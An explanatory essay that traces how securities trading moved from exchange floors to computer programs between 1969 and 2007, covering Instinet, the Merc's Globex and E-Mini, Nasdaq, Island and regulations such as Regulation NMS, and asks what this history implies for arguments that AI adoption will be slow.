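# How securities trading was automated: the high-frequency trading arms race and what it says about the speed of AI adoption

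## What was automated, and why it matters to the debate about AI

Securities trading is the buying and selling of financial instruments such as shares (part-ownership of a company) and bonds (tradable loans). Traders also deal in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. For most of the twentieth century, people traded by talking to one another, many of them on exchange floors in cities such as New York and Chicago. Between the 1990s and the 2010s, most trading in shares and futures passed to competing computer programs. Firms then spent heavily to make their programs microseconds (millionths of a second) faster than their rivals'.

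Researchers who disagree about how quickly artificial intelligence will spread through the economy have reason to study the automation of securities trading. Software took over a large, well-paid line of skilled work under intense competition, and it did so recently enough that we can date the process. The implications for AI depend on which parts of the work the software took over and how long that took.

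### One order, on the floor and in the book

In the early 1970s, an investor who wanted to buy 400 shares of a company on the New York Stock Exchange would phone her broker, the firm that traded on her behalf. The broker's office sent the order to a clerk at the edge of the trading floor, the clerk passed it to a floor broker, and the floor broker walked to the post where that company's shares traded. The specialist, the floor member responsible for running the market in those shares, stood at the post. The floor broker asked for the highest price anyone would currently pay and the lowest at which anyone would sell. He could then trade with another broker in the crowd, with a customer's order that the specialist was holding, or with the specialist, who also traded on his own account. Both sides wrote the trade down, an exchange employee reported the price to the public, and word went back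 to the investor along the same chain of people.

Chicago's futures exchanges had no specialist. Traders stood in a pit and shouted or signalled their prices to everyone around them, a method called open outcry.

In an electronic market the investor types the order, and in the simplest case her broker's computer forwards it to an exchange. The exchange keeps a limit order book, an electronic list of standing offers to buy and sell. Each entry is a limit order, which states a quantity and the worst price its owner will accept. Offers to buy are called bids. Suppose the book for this share looks like this:

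| Side | Price | Shares | Time of arrival | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer to sell | $20.03 | 400 | 10:00:03 | Trader C |
| Offer to sell | $20.02 | 200 | 10:00:04 | Trader B |
| Offer to sell | $20.02 | 300 | 10:00:01 | Trader A |
| Bid to buy | $20.00 | 200 | 09:59:58 | Trader D |
| Bid to buy | $20.00 | 500 | 10:00:02 | Trader E |
| Bid to buy | $19.99 | 600 | 09:59:50 | Trader F |

The best bid is $20.00 and the best offer is $20.02, so the bid-ask spread, the gap between them, is two cents. The investor sends a market order for 400 shares, an instruction to buy them immediately at the best prices available. The matching engine, the exchange's computer that pairs buyers with sellers, starts with the lowest offer price. Two traders are selling at $20.02, and the engine fills the earlier order first. The investor gets 300 shares from Trader A and 100 from Trader B, and pays $8,008.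 Ranking orders by price and then by time of arrival is called price-time priority.

Trader B still has 100 shares on offer. If another buyer now wants 300, that buyer gets 100 at $20.02 and 200 at $20.03, and the spread widens to three cents.

The investor could instead have placed a bid and waited for a seller. A bid of $20.00 would have joined the queue behind the 700 shares already there, while a bid of $20.01 would have gone to the front and narrowed the spread to one cent. Either bid might have saved her money, but she might have missed the trade if the price rose.

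Once the engine has made a match, the exchange reports the trade, and cash and shares change hands later in a step called settlement. The investor would hardly notice a delay of a thousandth of a second in any of this, but a professional trader would, because when two traders will accept the same price, the order that arrives first is filled first. Latency is the traders' term for the delay between an event in the market and the arrival of their response at the matching engine.

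### Four jobs

The term "automated trading" covers at least four jobs, which machines took over at different times and to different degrees.

Matching orders means deciding who trades with whom, and at what price. Specialists and pit traders once did this by voice, but the matching engine now does it using fixed rules. The job requires no forecasting or judgement, so the same orders arriving in the same sequence always produce the same trades. An exchange could automate matching completely while people at keyboards still made every trading decision.

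Executing large orders is harder. A pension fund that wants 500,000 shares cannot send one market order into the book above, which has only 900 on offer. The order would buy all 900, push up the price of the shares the fund still needs and alert everyone else to its plans. Traders at brokerage firms used to break such orders into pieces and judge when to send each one. An execution algorithm does the same, for instance by spreading the pieces over the day in proportion to trading volume. The fund can check the result by comparing its average price with the market's average price that day.

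A market maker continuously offers both to buy and to sell, and earns the difference between the two prices. If a market maker buys 100 shares at $20.00 and sells them at $20.02, it gains two dollars. If the price falls to $19.90 before it sells, it loses ten dollars, as much as five successful trades would earn. The job is therefore largely to change prices before someone else can trade against the old ones. Many high-frequency trading (HFT) firms do this work. They trade very fast, hold positions briefly and earn small profits on a great many trades.

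Choosing investments means deciding whether to own a share at all. A fund manager may need years to learn whether a decision was good, and even then may not be able to tell skill from luck. Firms have automated this work more slowly.

Algorithmic trading, the usual umbrella term, means any trading in which a program decides the timing, price or size of orders. It covers both programs that execute large orders and programs that make markets, which serve different purposes and often trade against each other.

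### The argument that AI will spread slowly

In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed economies gradually. They expect AI's large economic effects to take decades.

Their argument depends on distinguishing invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Invention means developing new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation means making products and applications that use those methods. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use the technology, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption grows. Each has its own obstacles, and a breakthrough in the laboratory does not remove the later ones. Narayanan's slides, which share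 the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, list some of the obstacles: researchers herd around the same ideas, products are less reliable than their test scores suggest, users need time to learn, and organisations, laws and norms have to change.

Safety is the first reason the two give for expecting delay. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting criminal risk or child maltreatment. Most used decades-old statistical techniques, largely because it is hard to foresee how a more complex model will behave outside its tests. They cite the health software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which looked accurate in the company's own validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the test data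 partly contained the answer. This evidence concerns decisions about patients, defendants and children, and may not apply well to a business where a bad decision costs the firm its own money.

Organisational change takes time even where nobody's safety is at stake. Narayanan and Kapoor draw on the economic historian Paul David, who studied the electrification of factories. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, the benefits hardly showed in productivity statistics. Gains came when owners redesigned their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor see early signs of the same lag in generative AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used it, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

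Automation can also take longer when errors during learning cause harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, could teach itself chess within hours by playing against itself because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but it took more than two decades because developers could not let the cars learn by crashing. Much of the knowledge inside organisations is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the loop in each sector.

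Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the easier a task is to measure with a benchmark, the less it tends to resemble the work that defines a profession. An AI system can pass a bar exam, for example, but lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions. Trading does not fit this argument well, because profit is easy to measure and is also what the firm wants.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay bears most directly on trading in what it says about the speed of AI adoption. It says its two authors had "not seen examples of rapid AI adoption in consequential tasks", even where no regulation prevented it. The essay calls the rate of adoption a key measure to watch, since very rapid adoption could leave regulators too late to act.

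They discuss arms races as a possible exception. They define an AI arms race as competitors deploying ever more powerful AI with inadequate oversight, so that careless firms drive out careful ones. They regard this as an old problem, familiar from steamboats, mining and meatpacking, where firms could make others bear the consequences of poor safety until regulation stopped them. They conclude that AI arms races will be specific to particular sectors and that regulating those sectors can deal with them, though they say regulators have been slow with social media. They leave military AI out of the analysis because it involves classified capabilities and dynamics of its own.

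An arms race in this sense is a race to cut corners on safety. Trading firms raced to be faster, which may or may not have made markets less safe, so evidence about one kind of race does not settle questions about the other.

Narayanan and Kapoor mention trading once, as an example of regulation following harm. They cite the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge and recovery in American share prices in which HFT is thought to have played a part, and the curbs that followed, such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. They thus treat automated trading as a consequential use of AI. If it is one, the pace at which firms automated trading is a direct test of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about speed. Many trading programs of that period were arguably AI only in a loose sense, because they followed rules that people had written, but the obstacles in the argument (safety,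 reorganisation and the consequences of errors) apply to ordinary software as well.

### What the two have written since

Narayanan and Kapoor are expanding the essay into a book and have restated its thesis several times. In September 2025 they published a guide to the thesis in their newsletter, which they had renamed AI as Normal Technology. They stressed that deployment is not the same as diffusion, because a company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new capability overnight and few may use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on a given day. They also wrote that competition in fields such as law and scientific research is so strong that gains from AI feed arms races instead of benefiting society. They acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely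 if AI systems became able to improve themselves.

*Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, published by AI as Normal Technology in June 2026, called the adoption of AI in software engineering "exceptionally rapid" and noted that the field has very few regulatory barriers. It argued that mass layoffs had not followed, because writing code is only the middle part of the job. Engineers still have to decide what to build, and they remain answerable for what they deliver. The paper cited research on 100,000 developers in which AI agents increased lines of code eightfold but software releases by only 30%.

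Whether this contradicts the 2025 sentence depends on what counts as a consequential task. Hospitals and banks run on software, so a coding error can do serious harm. But in the practice the two describe, engineers supervise the AI and check its work. The safer conclusion is that people can adopt a tool quickly while their occupation changes slowly, and that anyone using trading as a precedent has to say whether they mean the speed of adoption or the speed of occupational change.

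The general forecast has not changed. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself, and that the economic transformation would take place over a couple of decades. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that human and organisational change would limit the pace of transformation more than AI's capabilities would. They also observed that AI had progressed rapidly on tasks where success is easy to verify, and saw a growing gap between those tasks and open-ended ones.

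Kling (2026), in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, quotes Narayanan telling the interviewer Yascha Mounk that AI will do any task that people can specify precisely enough. People would keep the rest, including working out what to do next. Of the four trading jobs, matching orders can be specified precisely, and choosing investments is the hardest to specify.

### Three readings of the trading case

One reading of this history is that competition can overcome the usual delays in adopting new technology. A factory owner who kept his steam engine in 1900 could still sell his goods, but a market maker with out-of-date prices loses money to the first trader who notices, and keeps losing it until the prices change. When delay loses this much money, firms reorganise quickly or leave the business, and new firms with no old habits to unlearn take their place. Small start-ups began using HFT programs around 2000,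 and algorithmic trading went on to dominate the market in American shares. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the competitive benefits of AI might be great enough to make arms races an exception to the usual pattern of slow adoption. On this reading, AI should spread fast wherever one firm's adoption takes money directly from its rivals.

Someone who expects slow diffusion can tell the same story from an earlier starting date. Electronic trading dates from 1969, and exchanges were still closing floors in the 2010s, a span about as long as factories took to benefit from electricity. A finance researcher's short history of computers on Wall Street, written for the South African technology news site TechCentral, starts with the institutional investors of the early 1980s, which also gives a span of decades. A diffusion lag is measured from when a technology becomes usable. For electronic trading,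 that could be when the first electronic system appeared, when fast and cheap networks arrived, or when the rules let machines compete with the floor on equal terms. Adoption looks ordinary if measured from the first of these dates and very fast if measured from the last.

Trading may also be a special case that supports few conclusions about other work, in either direction. Orders were short, standardised messages long before computers handled them, and a firm learns within seconds or days whether a program is making money. Speed itself is also profitable, which is rare. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that few real-world tasks require superhuman speed, and give controlling nuclear reactors as an example of one that does. However, a commentator writing for O'Reilly, the technology publisher, rejects the idea that computers won at trading simply because they were faster, and also credits the scale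 at which they worked and their freedom from nerves. If a combination of features made the difference, trading should be compared with other tasks that share that combination, and a whole profession such as medicine or law may contain only a few of them.

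## Early electronic trading and the resistance to it, 1969 to 1997

In 1969 Instinet opened an electronic network on which banks, insurers and mutual funds could trade shares anonymously, at any hour and without a broker. Jerome Pustilnik and Herbert Behrens had incorporated the company two years earlier, according to the business profile *Instinet Corporation*. The technology worked, but 25 years later people still handled most trading in American shares and futures.

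Instinet grew slowly at first because investors in the 1970s still wanted to talk to a broker and the network needed links to the wider market, according to *Transformation & Regulation*, the SEC Historical Society's online history of American share markets. In 1982 Bill Lupien, who would soon be running Instinet, tried to win over Robert Fomon, chairman of the brokerage E.F. Hutton. By the society's account, Lupien asked Fomon to phone an order to Hutton's trading department, and promised to buy the same quantity and sell it at a profit before Fomon heard back. Lupien finished in seconds, while Fomon waited for minutes. Hutton backed the network's expansion. In 1987 Instinet's link to the New York Stock Exchange still depended on staff who printed out each order and carried it to a specialist. By 1990 Instinet's volume had reached about 13% of that exchange's.

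The exchanges automated too, but selectively. *Electronic Bulls and Bears* (1990), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, found that exchanges had introduced automatic execution of small orders with relative ease. The main losers were "two-dollar brokers", freelancers who handled overflow trades for busier colleagues. Systems for larger orders threatened more powerful people on the floor and remained controversial. Some designs protected the specialist. The Pacific Stock Exchange's 1979 system gave him 15 seconds to improve on the price of an incoming order before the computer completed the trade.

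Exchanges abroad had gone further. The Office of Technology Assessment described those in Toronto, Madrid, Brussels, Copenhagen, Zurich and Frankfurt as essentially "floorless" by 1990. *Insurgent capitalism* (MacKenzie and Pardo-Guerra, 2014) also lists Toronto and Paris among the early exchanges with electronic order books. Most American exchanges had chosen to limit automation to a level that kept specialists and floor brokers in work.

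### The Chicago Mercantile Exchange

This resistance is best documented at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (the Merc), a futures exchange. In *Mechanizing the Merc*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2015) reconstructed its automation mainly from interviews with 33 people in Chicago, because no public archives cover the subject. Twelve of them had worked on automating the Merc, and 13 had founded or worked for automated trading firms. He also drew on the memoirs of Leo Melamed, who led the push for electronic trading. The account therefore leans towards the supporters of electronic trading, who prevailed, although MacKenzie had also interviewed pit traders and watched them at work in 1999 and 2000, when the pits were still busy.

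Traders in the Merc's largest pit bought and sold Eurodollar futures, which are contracts on the interest rate for dollars held in banks outside the United States. On some days 2,000 people crowded into it. Brokers could see tall traders more easily, so some traders wore high heels, which the exchange eventually limited to two inches after people fell over. Traders also needed a voice that carried, a sense of who was about to panic, and a reputation for honouring spoken deals, and much of that skill would be useless at a screen.

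Until November 2000 the Merc was a membership organisation. Its members could vote on every important decision and on some trivial ones, such as the mustard in the break room. Melamed recalled that it had more than 200 committees. When regulators required traders to record their deals in pen instead of pencil, the change took eight months of negotiation. Brokers earned their living from the fees customers paid them to carry orders into the pit. Electronic trading might spare customers those fees, but customers had no vote.

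Melamed himself had long believed that futures trading needed open outcry. He changed his mind in 1986, just after he finished writing a science-fiction novel about a computer that ran five planets. He watched messengers run orders to a pit and drop some on the floor, and decided that a computer could do the job.

He also worried about losing Asian business to London. Financial markets were growing in Japan, Hong Kong and Singapore, where the working day fell during Chicago's night. Traders there could send their orders to the London International Financial Futures Exchange (LIFFE), whose pits opened before the Asian business day ended. An electronic system would let the Merc compete for those orders while its own pits were closed.

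In September 1987 the Merc announced that it would build such a system, later named Globex, with Reuters, the news and financial data company. According to *The Operation of Futures Markets*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's report, members accepted Globex on the terms that it would run only outside pit hours and that they would receive part of the revenue. MacKenzie writes that members approved the plan in a referendum that October, on condition that Globex never trade the same products as the pits while the pits were open. Globex ran from 6 p.m. to 6 a.m.

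Globex opened in 1992, five years after the agreement with Reuters. Negotiations with other exchanges had complicated the technical work. The Merc's rival, the Chicago Board of Trade, joined after a year of weekly meetings and withdrew in April 1994. Fewer than 25,000 contracts traded on a typical night, often far fewer, and at first most were products of a French partner exchange. One interviewee had installed Globex terminals at a Japanese bank, where they went unused. Reuters had spent around $100 million in return for a fee of $1 per trade. Even at $1 for every contract, 25,000 contracts a night would have earned it only about $6 million a year.

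### The Board of Trade's electronic pit

Before joining Globex, the Board of Trade had tried to build a different kind of electronic market. Its Aurora project, announced in March 1989 with Apple and two other technology companies, was to show a trading pit on a Macintosh screen. Each trader quoting the best price would appear as an icon with the quantity on offer, and a user would click on the trader she wanted to deal with. As on the trading floor, a trader could not be in two pits at once. Globex, by contrast, showed only an anonymous order book and used price-time priority.

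The two designs reflected a dispute about favouritism. Brokers in the pits had formed groups that pooled their fees, and many people suspected them of steering profitable customer orders to one another. Melamed prominently opposed the broker groups and did not want them to continue electronically. Don Serpico, who ran the Merc's information systems, said of the Board of Trade, "They wanted to pick their brother-in-law". Undercover FBI agents recorded conversations at both exchanges, which led to the indictment of 45 traders and a clerk in August 1989.

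MacKenzie thinks most pit traders might well have preferred a system like Aurora. The Board of Trade cancelled it because networks of the time could not transmit the position of every icon around the world. By the time networks could do this, Chicago's electronic trading had developed on Globex. Aurora would have let a trader choose to deal with a friend even when a stranger was faster, but Globex's rule gave priority to the faster order, which later gave firms a reason to spend money on speed.

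### Threats from outside

MacKenzie argues that the Merc moved towards automation in episodes rather than steadily, mostly in response to threats from elsewhere, and that the outcome could have been different. Competition for Asian business prompted the first episode, and the second began with a rival's new product.

In June 1997 Dow Jones licensed its well-known share index to the Board of Trade as the basis for a futures contract. The Merc already had a successful contract on another index, the S&P 500, but each contract was equivalent to about $500,000 of shares, too much for most private investors. Melamed and his allies designed a version worth about $50,000, called the E-Mini, and proposed to trade it on Globex during the day. Opponents said this broke the promise of 1987. Melamed replied that the E-Mini was a different contract from the one in the pit, and the exchange's lawyer agreed.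 The death threats Melamed had received during the dispute over broker groups resumed. The E-Mini began trading on 9 September 1997, a month before the Board of Trade's contract.

The Merc still had to attract buyers and sellers to the new contract, and Bill Shepard, an ally of Melamed's, came up with the solution. After the Merc halved the size of the pit contract that autumn, five E-Minis were worth exactly one pit contract. If the two prices drifted apart, a trader could buy the cheaper and sell the more expensive for a nearly riskless profit. The Merc put more than 100 Globex terminals on a stand overlooking the pit, where traders used hand signals and radios to work with partners below. Their trading kept the two prices close, so the screen offered much the same market as the pit. Volume grew rapidly, and the electronic contract soon began to overtake the older one.

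Member ownership helps explain why outside threats had this effect. Normally, a broker who voted for electronic trading was voting to cut his own income, even if the exchange as a whole would have benefited. But when another exchange was about to take the customers, he stood to lose income however he voted, and an electronic market might at least keep the business in Chicago. Competition from European electronic exchanges later forced a much larger change that emptied the pits.

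Electronic trading faced other obstacles besides ownership. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's staff, a complete futures order took about three seconds, from the customer's telephone call to the confirmation. Computers of the 1980s were not obviously faster. Traders also prefer to deal where others are already dealing, which favours an established market over a new one. Trading on Globex might have stayed light in 1992 even without the members' restriction.

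The E-Mini's success suggests, however, that the restriction mattered a great deal. Trading on Globex took off once the Merc offered a popular product there in the daytime, though the smaller contract also drew in new customers. A good part of the delay at the Merc, then, came from people who expected to lose from the technology and had the power to hold it back. A competitor could overcome their opposition much faster than factories could go through the learning and redesign that slowed the gains from electricity.

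### Nasdaq and the traders who worked around it

Nasdaq had no trading floor, but its dealers still protected their role as middlemen from automation. It began in 1971 as a set of screens run by the National Association of Securities Dealers, whose members traded shares by telephone. A 1963 study by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, had suggested that computers might eventually match orders and complete trades. The dealers adopted a more limited system that displayed their prices but still required customers to trade through a dealer.

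American shares then traded in eighths of a dollar, so the narrowest possible spread was 12.5 cents. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers in many Nasdaq shares avoided odd eighths, which kept the spread at 25 cents or more. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at unchanged prices lost at least $250 instead of $125. Investigators later found recordings of incriminating telephone calls between dealers, who reportedly paid $910 million to settle the resulting claims.

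In 1984 Nasdaq introduced the Small Order Execution System, which automatically filled private investors' small orders at a dealer's quoted price and saved the dealers labour. Some dealers stopped processing these orders during the crash of October 1987. Under pressure from the SEC, Nasdaq made the quotes binding from the end of June 1988, for up to 1,000 shares at a time in heavily traded companies.

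Professional traders quickly found another use for the system. In most shares, one dealer followed the market closely and changed its price before the others. A trader watching the screens could buy at a slow dealer's old price and later sell to someone else for more, an early, manual form of what is now called latency arbitrage. The dealers called these traders "SOES bandits", after the system's initials, and persuaded the SEC to approve a rule excluding professionals, which the traders overturned in court. By the mid-1990s more than 2,000 people did this full time, many of them around Broad Street in Manhattan.

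Thomas Peterffy, a Hungarian-born trader, had meanwhile been trying to take people out of trading altogether. He bought a seat on the American Stock Exchange in 1977, according to *Thomas Peterffy*, a profile by SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association. He used a computer model to price options, which are contracts giving the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. But the trades took place in a pit, so he and his engineers built early tablet computers to carry onto the floor, where one caught fire.

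New Hampshire Public Radio (2012) reported that in 1987 Peterffy's team wired a Nasdaq terminal to their own computer, which traded without anyone typing. A senior Nasdaq official objected that the rules required users to enter every order through the keyboard, and gave the team a week to comply. They built a robot with rubber fingers to press the keys. Peterffy's program could already choose trades and send orders, so the robot's only purpose was to satisfy a rule written for people.

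Josh Levine, a programmer who worked with the Broad Street traders, used software to get around the same terminals. According to MacKenzie and Pardo-Guerra, he wrote a program that imitated the printer attached to a Nasdaq terminal to capture reports of completed trades. He extended this into a full trading system called Watcher. Levine and his business partner, Jeffrey Citron, then noticed that one Watcher user often wanted to buy a share at the same price another wanted to sell it for. The two orders went unfilled because dealers rarely let customers trade with each other inside the spread.

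On 16 February 1996 Levine and Citron launched Island, an electronic order book in which those users could trade directly. Its prices moved in steps of 1/256 of a dollar, so a trader could improve on a dealer's quote by less than half a cent. Levine published the technical details firms needed to connect their own computers. A user in New York could get a response in about two milliseconds (thousandths of a second), compared with up to two seconds on Instinet. Two years later Island had four employees and handled 4% of trading in Nasdaq shares. New federal rules would help it grow much larger, but Levine and Citron had started it without needing a vote by Nasdaq's dealers.

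## The rules that favoured machines, 1997 to 2007

In 1996 a Nasdaq dealer could quote one price on the public screens and offer a better one to other professionals on a private network such as Instinet. He had no duty to show a customer's limit order to the market, even when it beat every dealer's price. Over the next eleven years, American and European regulators took away these and other advantages of the established middlemen. The SEC mainly wanted small investors to get better prices. Traflet and Gruver (2015) argue in *The Quixotic Quest for Fairness* that its rules also made room for high-frequency trading.

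### Private prices become public

The SEC set out its Order Handling Rules in *Order Execution Obligations* (1996). A 1997 notice of the same title moved their start to 20 January 1997.

One rule required a dealer or specialist who received a customer's limit order at a better price than his own quote to publish the order or pass it to a system that would. Suppose dealers are bidding $20 for a share and offering it at $20.25, and a customer offers to sell 500 shares at $20.125. Her dealer could previously have kept the order to himself while other investors paid $20.25. Under the new rule, her offer appeared on the screen as the best price, and the spread halved to 12.5 cents.

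Another rule covered the private networks, which the SEC called electronic communications networks (ECNs). A dealer who posted a better price on an ECN also had to put that price in his public quote, unless the ECN published it and let other brokers trade at it. An ECN's best price could now appear beside the dealers' quotes, where any broker could act on it. A firm whose program sent orders to Island could therefore compete for customers it could not reach before.

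D.E. Shaw, a firm that traded by computer, wrote to the SEC to support the rule on limit orders. Many others who wrote feared that publicity would take away the ECNs' anonymity and therefore their business, but the ECNs grew quickly.

Their legal position was awkward, however, because they did much of what an exchange does but had registered as brokers. Regulation ATS, which the SEC adopted in December 1998, let an "alternative trading system" either become an exchange, with a duty to police its members, or remain a broker with some extra obligations. In particular, a system with at least 5% of the trading in a share had to publish its best orders, including those from investors who were not dealers. The regulation made it easier to start an electronic market. Each new market gave automated traders another place to post prices by computer and another set of prices to compare.

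### From sixteenths to cents

American share prices had moved in eighths of a dollar since the eighteenth century. In 1997 the New York Stock Exchange agreed to adopt decimals, three months after two members of Congress introduced a bill to require them, according to Traflet and Gruver. The exchange first cut its minimum price change to a sixteenth of a dollar. The SEC then ordered all the exchanges to plan the switch to decimals, and by April 2001 they were trading in cents.

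Suppose a market maker buys 1,000 shares at the bid and sells them at the offer, in a heavily traded share whose spread equals the minimum price step. If the step is a sixteenth of a dollar, or 6.25 cents, she earns $62.50. If it is one cent, she earns $10 and must trade 6,250 shares to earn the same $62.50. If staff and paperwork cost her $15 each time, the smaller step turns her profit of $47.50 on 1,000 shares into a loss of $5, while a program that does the same work for 50 cents still makes $9.50.

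Smaller steps also meant that prices changed more often. If a market maker quotes in sixteenths and the share's value falls by two cents before she sells, she may not need to change her prices at all. In cents, the best offer probably falls from $20.01 to $19.99, and she loses $10 on the shares she bought at $20.00. Rivals could also get ahead of her in the queue more cheaply, because improving on her price by one step cost them $10 on 1,000 shares instead of $62.50. Few people could revise prices that often in more than a handful of stocks, but a program could do it in hundreds.

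Large investors also needed programs, because fewer shares were now on offer at the best price. Sellers who had once gathered at a single price could spread across about six. A pension fund therefore had to split its order into smaller pieces, which made execution algorithms more useful.

The example shows the largest effect. Market makers lost less on thinly traded shares, because spreads there stayed well above a cent. Traflet and Gruver write that the change hurt the Wall Street desks that traded large blocks of shares, and pushed firms towards automation and towards trading for their own profit. They also quote a broker who thought market makers who earned less would commit less capital and leave prices more volatile.

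### An experiment with automated quotes

Algorithmic trading grew in the early 2000s while spreads narrowed. The programs may have narrowed the spreads, or they may have gone where trading was already becoming cheaper. A change at the New York Stock Exchange in 2003 gave researchers a way to distinguish between these explanations.

Specialists at the New York Stock Exchange had been publishing their best prices by hand. In 1995 the exchange told the SEC that, of the electronically delivered limit orders that improved on the best price, 93% appeared in the specialist's quote within two minutes. Two minutes is a very long time for a program to wait for a correct price. In early 2003 the exchange introduced autoquote, software that updated the published price whenever the order book changed. It switched shares over in stages.

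Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld used this staggered introduction as a natural experiment in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, published in 2011. A share that already had autoquote should have attracted more algorithmic trading than one without it. By comparing the two groups over the same weeks, the researchers could set aside changes that affected the whole market. They could not see which orders came from programs so, as they explained in a 2007 draft, they used the volume of electronic messages, adjusted for the amount of trading, as a proxy.

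They found that quoted and effective spreads both narrowed after the switch, particularly for large companies. The effective spread compares the prices traders actually paid with the midpoint between the best bid and offer. Market makers lost less to better-informed traders. More of the news about a company reached its share price through revised quotes, and less through trades at old prices.

This is good evidence that algorithmic trading made large companies' shares cheaper to trade in 2003, but it depends on the assumption that autoquote affected spreads only by encouraging algorithmic trading. Autoquote also gave people watching a screen fresher prices and immediately displayed any order that narrowed the spread, so some of the improvement might have come without algorithms. Message traffic also combines the activity of pension funds' execution programs with that of high-frequency market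 makers, and the two may affect the market differently. Finally, a spread measures the cost of a small trade in ordinary conditions, and is a poor guide to the cost of buying half a million shares or selling during a crash.

### Protection for automated prices only

A trade-through is a trade at a worse price than another market is displaying. An older rule restricted trade-throughs in shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange and protected slow manual prices as well as electronic ones, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trade-Through Rule Reform* explains. An electronic market might therefore have to send an order to the exchange's floor and wait. The floor had up to 30 seconds to reply over the official link between exchanges, the SEC wrote in *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026).

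In April 2005 the SEC voted three to two to adopt a replacement, Regulation NMS (short for "national market system"), The Washington Times (2005) reported. It came into force in 2007. *Regulation NMS* (2005) cites an estimate by the SEC's staff that one trade in 40 took place at a worse price than the best on display, or about 98,000 trades a day in Nasdaq shares alone. The regulation's central provision, the order protection rule, extended the restriction on such trades, known as trade-throughs, to Nasdaq shares. But it protected a price only if a computer could trade against it immediately. To qualify, the exchange had to fill an incoming order automatically, reply at once and update its quote, with no person involved.

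If a specialist took even a few seconds to respond, other markets could now ignore his price. This gave the New York Stock Exchange a strong reason to automate, which it did with a system called the Hybrid Market. Regulation NMS also capped the fee for trading against a protected price at 0.3 cents a share and kept the minimum price step at one cent for nearly all shares.

The order protection rule made fast links between exchanges valuable too. Suppose a broker wants 1,000 shares when Exchange A has 200 on offer at $20.01 and Exchange B has 1,000 at $20.02. Exchange B may not sell to her at $20.02 while the better offer stands at A, unless she sends A an order for those 200 shares at the same time. She sends one order to A for 200 and another to B for 800, and expects to pay $20,018.

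Her first order reaches A almost immediately, but the second takes two milliseconds to reach B. The offer at B belongs to a market maker with a server beside A and a link between the exchanges that takes one millisecond. The market maker's program detects the purchase at A and, because the buyer may want more, raises its offer at B to $20.03 before her order arrives. If she still wants all 1,000 shares, she pays $20,026. If she had been free to ignore A, she could have bought them all at B for $20,020.

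The market maker earned an extra $8 on one order because its link was fast. With a link that took three milliseconds, it would have sold at the old price. The broker also has a reason to buy a faster line to B, or to time her orders so that they arrive together. She might have split the order even without the rule, because A's shares were cheaper, but the rule took away her choice and made her behaviour easier to predict.

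Traders also had to know what the best price was. Traflet and Gruver point out that the official system for calculating it was fairly slow, so high-frequency firms built faster ones of their own. The SEC allowed a trade under the rule if the price would have been acceptable at any moment in the previous second, even though a single millisecond decided who got the better price in the example. It thought that policing shorter intervals would cost more than it was worth.

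### Europe opens its exchanges to rivals

The European Union's first Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID) took effect in November 2007. Some member states, including France, Italy and Spain, had required many share trades to take place on their national exchanges. MiFID ended these requirements and created a legal category for competing electronic markets, much as Regulation ATS had done in the United States. One such market, Chi-X, had opened in March 2007 with Instinet's backing.

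Most European exchanges already had electronic order books, so MiFID had no large trading floors to displace. It helped automated traders by allowing the same share to trade in several places, because whenever the price moved in one, the orders waiting in the others were briefly out of date. MiFID required brokers to seek the best overall result for customers, considering price, cost, speed and the likelihood of completing the trade. It did not require them to respect the best displayed price on every order, but high-frequency trading still spread in Europe.

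### Regulation or competition

The case that regulation drove automation is strongest in American shares. Nasdaq's dealers had kept customers' orders apart for 25 years, and the New York Stock Exchange still displayed mostly manual prices when the SEC proposed Regulation NMS. Each market changed within a few years of a rule that removed its advantage. Investment Executive's *Regulation NMS is accepted by the SEC* reported that the new rule was one reason given for the New York exchange's bid for Archipelago, an electronic rival, and for Nasdaq's decision to buy Instinet.

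But ECNs were competing with the dealers before the rules changed. In January 1996, a year before the Order Handling Rules, Instinet alone handled about 15% of Nasdaq's volume, and 20% in the 250 most heavily traded shares. By then, according to a history in Markets Media, ECNs were fast becoming a real alternative to the dealers. Regulation NMS came too late to explain the early growth of algorithmic trading. Its order protection rule came into force in 2007, and a draft paper by Hendershott and colleagues from that year already described a sharp increase over the previous decade.

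Futures markets are the clearest evidence that regulation alone does not explain why trading became electronic. A futures contract normally trades only on the exchange that created it, so there are no rival prices to protect, and Regulation NMS does not apply. Futures trading still became electronic in roughly the same years. The Merc's E-Mini succeeded as an electronically traded contract in 1997 because a rival exchange threatened to take the business. The Toronto and Paris stock exchanges had electronic order books well before any of these rules.

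Some of the American rules also removed delays that earlier regulation had caused. The old trade-through rule, which regulators had approved, required fast markets to wait for slow ones. When the SEC stopped protecting manual prices in 2007, it was partly removing this obstacle.

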